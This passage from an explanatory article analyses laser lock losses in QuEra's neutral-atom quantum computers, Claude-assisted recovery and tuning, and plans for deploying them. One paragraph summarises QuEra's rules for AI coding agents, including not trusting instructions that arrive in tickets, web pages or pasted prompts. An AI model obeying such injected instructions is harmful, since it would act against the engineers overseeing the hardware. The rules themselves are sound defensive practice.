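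This creates two separate requirements. If λ is the number of lock losses per hour in the whole machine and R is the average time to recover, in hours, the fraction of time lost is approximately

D = λR.

The chance that a computation lasting T hours finishes without a lock loss is

P = e^(−λT).

A quick recovery lowers R, which reduces downtime. But R doesn't appear in the second formula, so a quick recovery doesn't save the computation that was running when the lock broke. Only a lower λ can make such losses less likely, and that takes better tuning or a quieter laser.

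If ten lasers each lose their lock once a week, λ is 10/168, or about 0.06 per hour. Claude's program would reduce the downtime from 0.74% to 0.01%. The next table shows how often a computation would finish at this rate and if each laser lost its lock once every 13 weeks.

| Length of computation | One loss per laser per week | One loss per laser per 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 99.5% |
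| 10 hours | 55% | 96% |
| 24 hours | 24% | 90% |
| 72 hours | 1.4% | 72% |

So a machine could be available 99.99% of the time and still finish only one day-long computation in four. The formula assumes that the losses are independent and that each one ruins the computation. If one knock to the table often unlocked several lasers at once, there would be fewer separate interruptions and the chance of finishing would be somewhat higher.

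The computer can't pause a computation while a gate laser recovers, because rubidium qubits keep their information for about a second and a typical recovery takes several seconds. Error correction could preserve the information for longer, but it requires gates, which use the laser. The computer also can't save a backup copy first, as an ordinary computer would, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown quantum state to be copied.

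Losing some lasers should do less harm. If the lasers that load new atoms stop for six seconds, for example, the machine might be able to continue with atoms it has in reserve. For the gate lasers, QuEra could keep a spare laser locked and switch to it within milliseconds, but each spare would also need maintenance.

The 19-hour run after the tuning ruled out only rates above about one lock loss every six hours. By the same rule of three, to show that a laser loses its lock no more than once every 13 weeks, the team would need to run one laser for 39 weeks without a loss, or ten lasers for about four weeks.

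### Does one computation last for days?

QuEra describes Libra as a class of machine that can run programs on logical qubits "for hours or days". How much work a lost laser lock would ruin depends on whether such a program is one unbroken computation or a series of shorter ones. Quantum computers usually repeat a calculation many times to get a reliable answer. If the program consists of such repetitions, a lost lock would spoil only the current one.

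A million operations run one after another would take a day only if each took 86 milliseconds. At one millisecond each, they would take 17 minutes, and running some in parallel would shorten this further. With the ten lasers in the example, a 17-minute computation would have a 98% chance of finishing without a lock loss, even at one loss per laser per week. QuEra hasn't given the length of Libra's longest unbroken computation, but these figures suggest that a job lasting days would often consist of repetitions of a shorter computation. The machine would still have to detect each lost lock and discard the affected results.

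The problem is much more serious for the machine after Libra, which QuEra (2026) plans to start using in-house in 2028 or 2029. That machine is planned to have more than 1,000 logical qubits and run about a billion operations. At one millisecond each, a billion consecutive operations would take 11.6 days. In that time, the ten lasers would together lose their locks an average of 16 or 17 times. The computation would have a 90% chance of success only if each laser lost its lock no more than about once in three years.

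QuEra is trying to make its error-corrected operations faster and to run more of them in parallel, which would reduce how long the lasers must stay stable. The planned machine is meant to have about four times as many logical qubits as Libra but run a thousand times as many operations, so the extra qubits alone won't keep the computations short.

### The two error rates

QuEra's team uses LER for both the *Logical Error Rate* and the *Laser Error Rate*. The first is the chance that an operation on logical qubits goes wrong despite error correction. QuEra doesn't define the second precisely, but λ, the number of lock losses per hour, is a natural way to measure it. QuEra says the two rates "carry equal weight" for a customer, because a failed result looks the same whether a logical error or a laser error caused it.

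The two rates can be combined in one formula. If p is the logical error rate per operation and N is the number of operations, the chance that a computation avoids both kinds of failure is about

P = e^(−(Np + λT)).

Libra's planned logical error rate is one in a million. For a computation of a million operations, Np is therefore 1, and even with perfect lasers only 37% of such computations would finish without a logical error. Lock losses reduce the chance of success by the same factor when λT is also 1, an average of one lock loss per computation. In the example with ten lasers, λT is about 0.6 for a ten-hour computation, which reduces the chance of success from 37% to 20%. For a 17-minute computation, λT is less than 0.02, and lock losses hardly change the chance of success.

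Customers would probably run shorter computations or repeat them, so they do not have to accept a 37% success rate. The comparison still shows that QuEra's claim of equal weight is right for long computations but exaggerated for short ones.

Engineers also have to reduce the two rates in different ways. Using more physical qubits for each logical qubit can lower the logical error rate, provided the physical errors are rare enough and don't affect too many atoms at once. A lost lock affects every atom that the laser drives, so adding qubits doesn't protect against it.

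A laser that stays locked can also raise the logical error rate, because its noise makes individual gates less accurate. *Update On Next Level Quantum Computing* (NextBigFuture, 2026) summarises figures from QuEra's roadmap presentation. The company's two-qubit gates had a fidelity of 99.77%, or 99.96% excluding cases in which an atom escaped. The average over large zones of atoms was 99.74%.

For logical qubits to work well, the lasers have to maintain this quality across thousands of atoms for the whole computation. That includes keeping their frequency within QuEra's illustrative limit of ±1 kilohertz. Claude's tuning is relevant to both error rates because it reduced the noise and the number of lost locks.

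### Installing the program on live machines

QuEra named three next steps in August: running the recovery program on live machines, packaging the tuning as a standalone tool, and applying the method to other subsystems. As of early December, QuEra does not appear to have reported completing any of them.

On the testbed, the program managed one laser, with no customer jobs to protect. On a live machine, it also has to work with the software that runs the jobs. When a lock breaks, that software needs to stop the job, discard the affected results and wait until the laser is ready. It should probably also test the light on the atoms before it starts the next job.

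Several lasers may lose their locks at once, for instance when someone bumps the table. If the lasers share one wavemeter, their recovery programs may have to take turns. Five lasers that each need 12 seconds would then take a minute to recover. That would still be much faster than an expert, but the 700 trials on the testbed didn't cover this situation.

QuEra's rules for AI-written code, published in July, suit this stage well. QuEra keeps them in the same repository as the code, so agents working there find them automatically. A general file covers areas such as secrets, network access and human approval, and the folders closest to the hardware have their own stricter rules. Agents can't directly change protected versions of the code, and they aren't allowed to trust an instruction just because it arrived in a ticket, a web page or a pasted prompt.

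When QuEra's engineers reviewed the first version of these rules, they found a reference to a file that existed on only one computer. A program developed on one testbed could easily contain a similar mistake, such as a threshold that suits only that laser, and the mistake could affect every machine that receives the update. QuEra could limit the risk by installing the program on one machine first and, for some weeks, having an engineer approve or reject each recovery it proposes.

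### Packaging the tuning

The tuning needs a connection to Claude, which some customers may not allow. QuEra offers on-premises machines partly for organisations that want to run their own algorithms in secure environments. Such a customer could use the recovery program, which needs no AI, but might have to tune the lasers by hand until QuEra packages the tuning as well. MHS is also still a limited preview, which gives QuEra another reason not to depend on a live agent at customers' sites.

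Tuning takes a laser out of service too. A schedule like Aquila's leaves 38 hours a week for maintenance, enough for two 16-hour searches like the one noze describes, so tuning ten lasers one after another would take five weeks. A packaged tool could probably work much faster by starting from good settings and checking only whether they had become worse. It would also need a rule for when to run, since a machine can't stop for tuning in the middle of a long computation.

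### Extending the method to other subsystems

QuEra expects the same approach to work elsewhere in its machines, but The Quantum Insider points out that the company gave no test results for other subsystems. The laser was a favourable case because its instruments could confirm a repair, the engineers could set safe limits, and a failed attempt rarely did lasting harm. Calibrating the strength or timing of laser pulses may be similar. A vacuum leak would be much harder to repair this way because software can detect it but can't seal it. QuEra would also have to write an MHS driver for each component that lacks one.

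Moving the atoms is a promising candidate for automation because it involves so many calibrations. An array of 100 sites has 9,900 possible moves from one site to another. Radio-frequency tones steer the tweezers, and the correction for a move depends on the exact frequencies, so engineers can't simply reuse it for the same movement elsewhere in the array.

QuEra's software team is trying to design the machine to need fewer calibrations. It proposes a limited set of fixed paths, called lanes, which engineers calibrate in advance. An atom may need two hops along these lanes to make a journey that would otherwise take one. In a preliminary comparison on 18 test programs, the best set of lanes gave better results on 7 of them, assuming each uncalibrated move reduced fidelity by 2%. Nobody has yet measured the actual loss from an uncalibrated move.

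Reducing the number of settings is a useful alternative to automating everything, because a machine with fewer settings needs less maintenance whether a person, an optimiser or an agent does the work. The two approaches can also be combined, since software could keep a small set of lanes calibrated more easily than thousands of separate moves.

### Simulating the machine first

QuEra is also building a *digital twin*, a simulation meant to reproduce the whole computer, including its controllers, optics and lasers. *Introducing PPVM* describes the first public component, the Pauli Propagation Virtual Machine. It simulates the qubits together with their noise, the loss of atoms and the ordinary software that controls the qubits. It does not yet include the lasers.

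With a complete twin, engineers could simulate a lock loss halfway through a long computation and find out how quickly the control software must react, or how many later results it should discard. PPVM already lets researchers add their own description of a gate's errors, so they could estimate how a laser slightly off its frequency would affect a logical qubit. They would still need the testbed to find out how often real lasers fail and in what ways.

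An AI agent called autotune sped up PPVM much as Claude had improved the recovery program, by proposing changes, measuring their effects and keeping the useful ones. In one set of experiments on the simulator, it kept 3 of 8 attempted changes. The best change in another set avoided copying data that the program would soon discard, which cut one step from 2.62 seconds to 0.52. The team also reverted a shortcut that dropped small terms before they could add up to something important.

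QuEra's most recent AI project is a $12 million effort to design AI-driven error correction for fault-tolerant machines, led by Harvard and funded by the US Department of Energy. QuEra (2026) announced on 23 November that it had joined. The work could lower the logical error rate, but the lasers will still need separate improvements.

### A competitor with the same problem

Other makers of neutral-atom computers also need their machines to run without a physicist beside each one. *Building a 1000-Qubit Neutral Atom Quantum Processor for High-Performance Computing Centers* describes a ytterbium-atom machine that the company planqc has installed at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany. The machine connects directly to the centre's software. The project lists stability and long-term autonomous operation among its main engineering challenges. Its summary gives no recovery times or staffing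 figures, so we can't tell from it whether QuEra is ahead.

QuEra's plans for supercomputing centres are at an earlier stage than its press release might suggest. The company names HPE, the maker of Cray supercomputers, as its partner for connecting on-premises machines to these centres. HPE (2026) describes research relationships with eight companies, including QuEra, to build shared testbeds and compare different kinds of quantum computer, but it doesn't announce the installation of a QuEra machine. The testbeds could be a good place to try the recovery program away from Boston, because HPE's staff would be on site without QuEra's laser experts.
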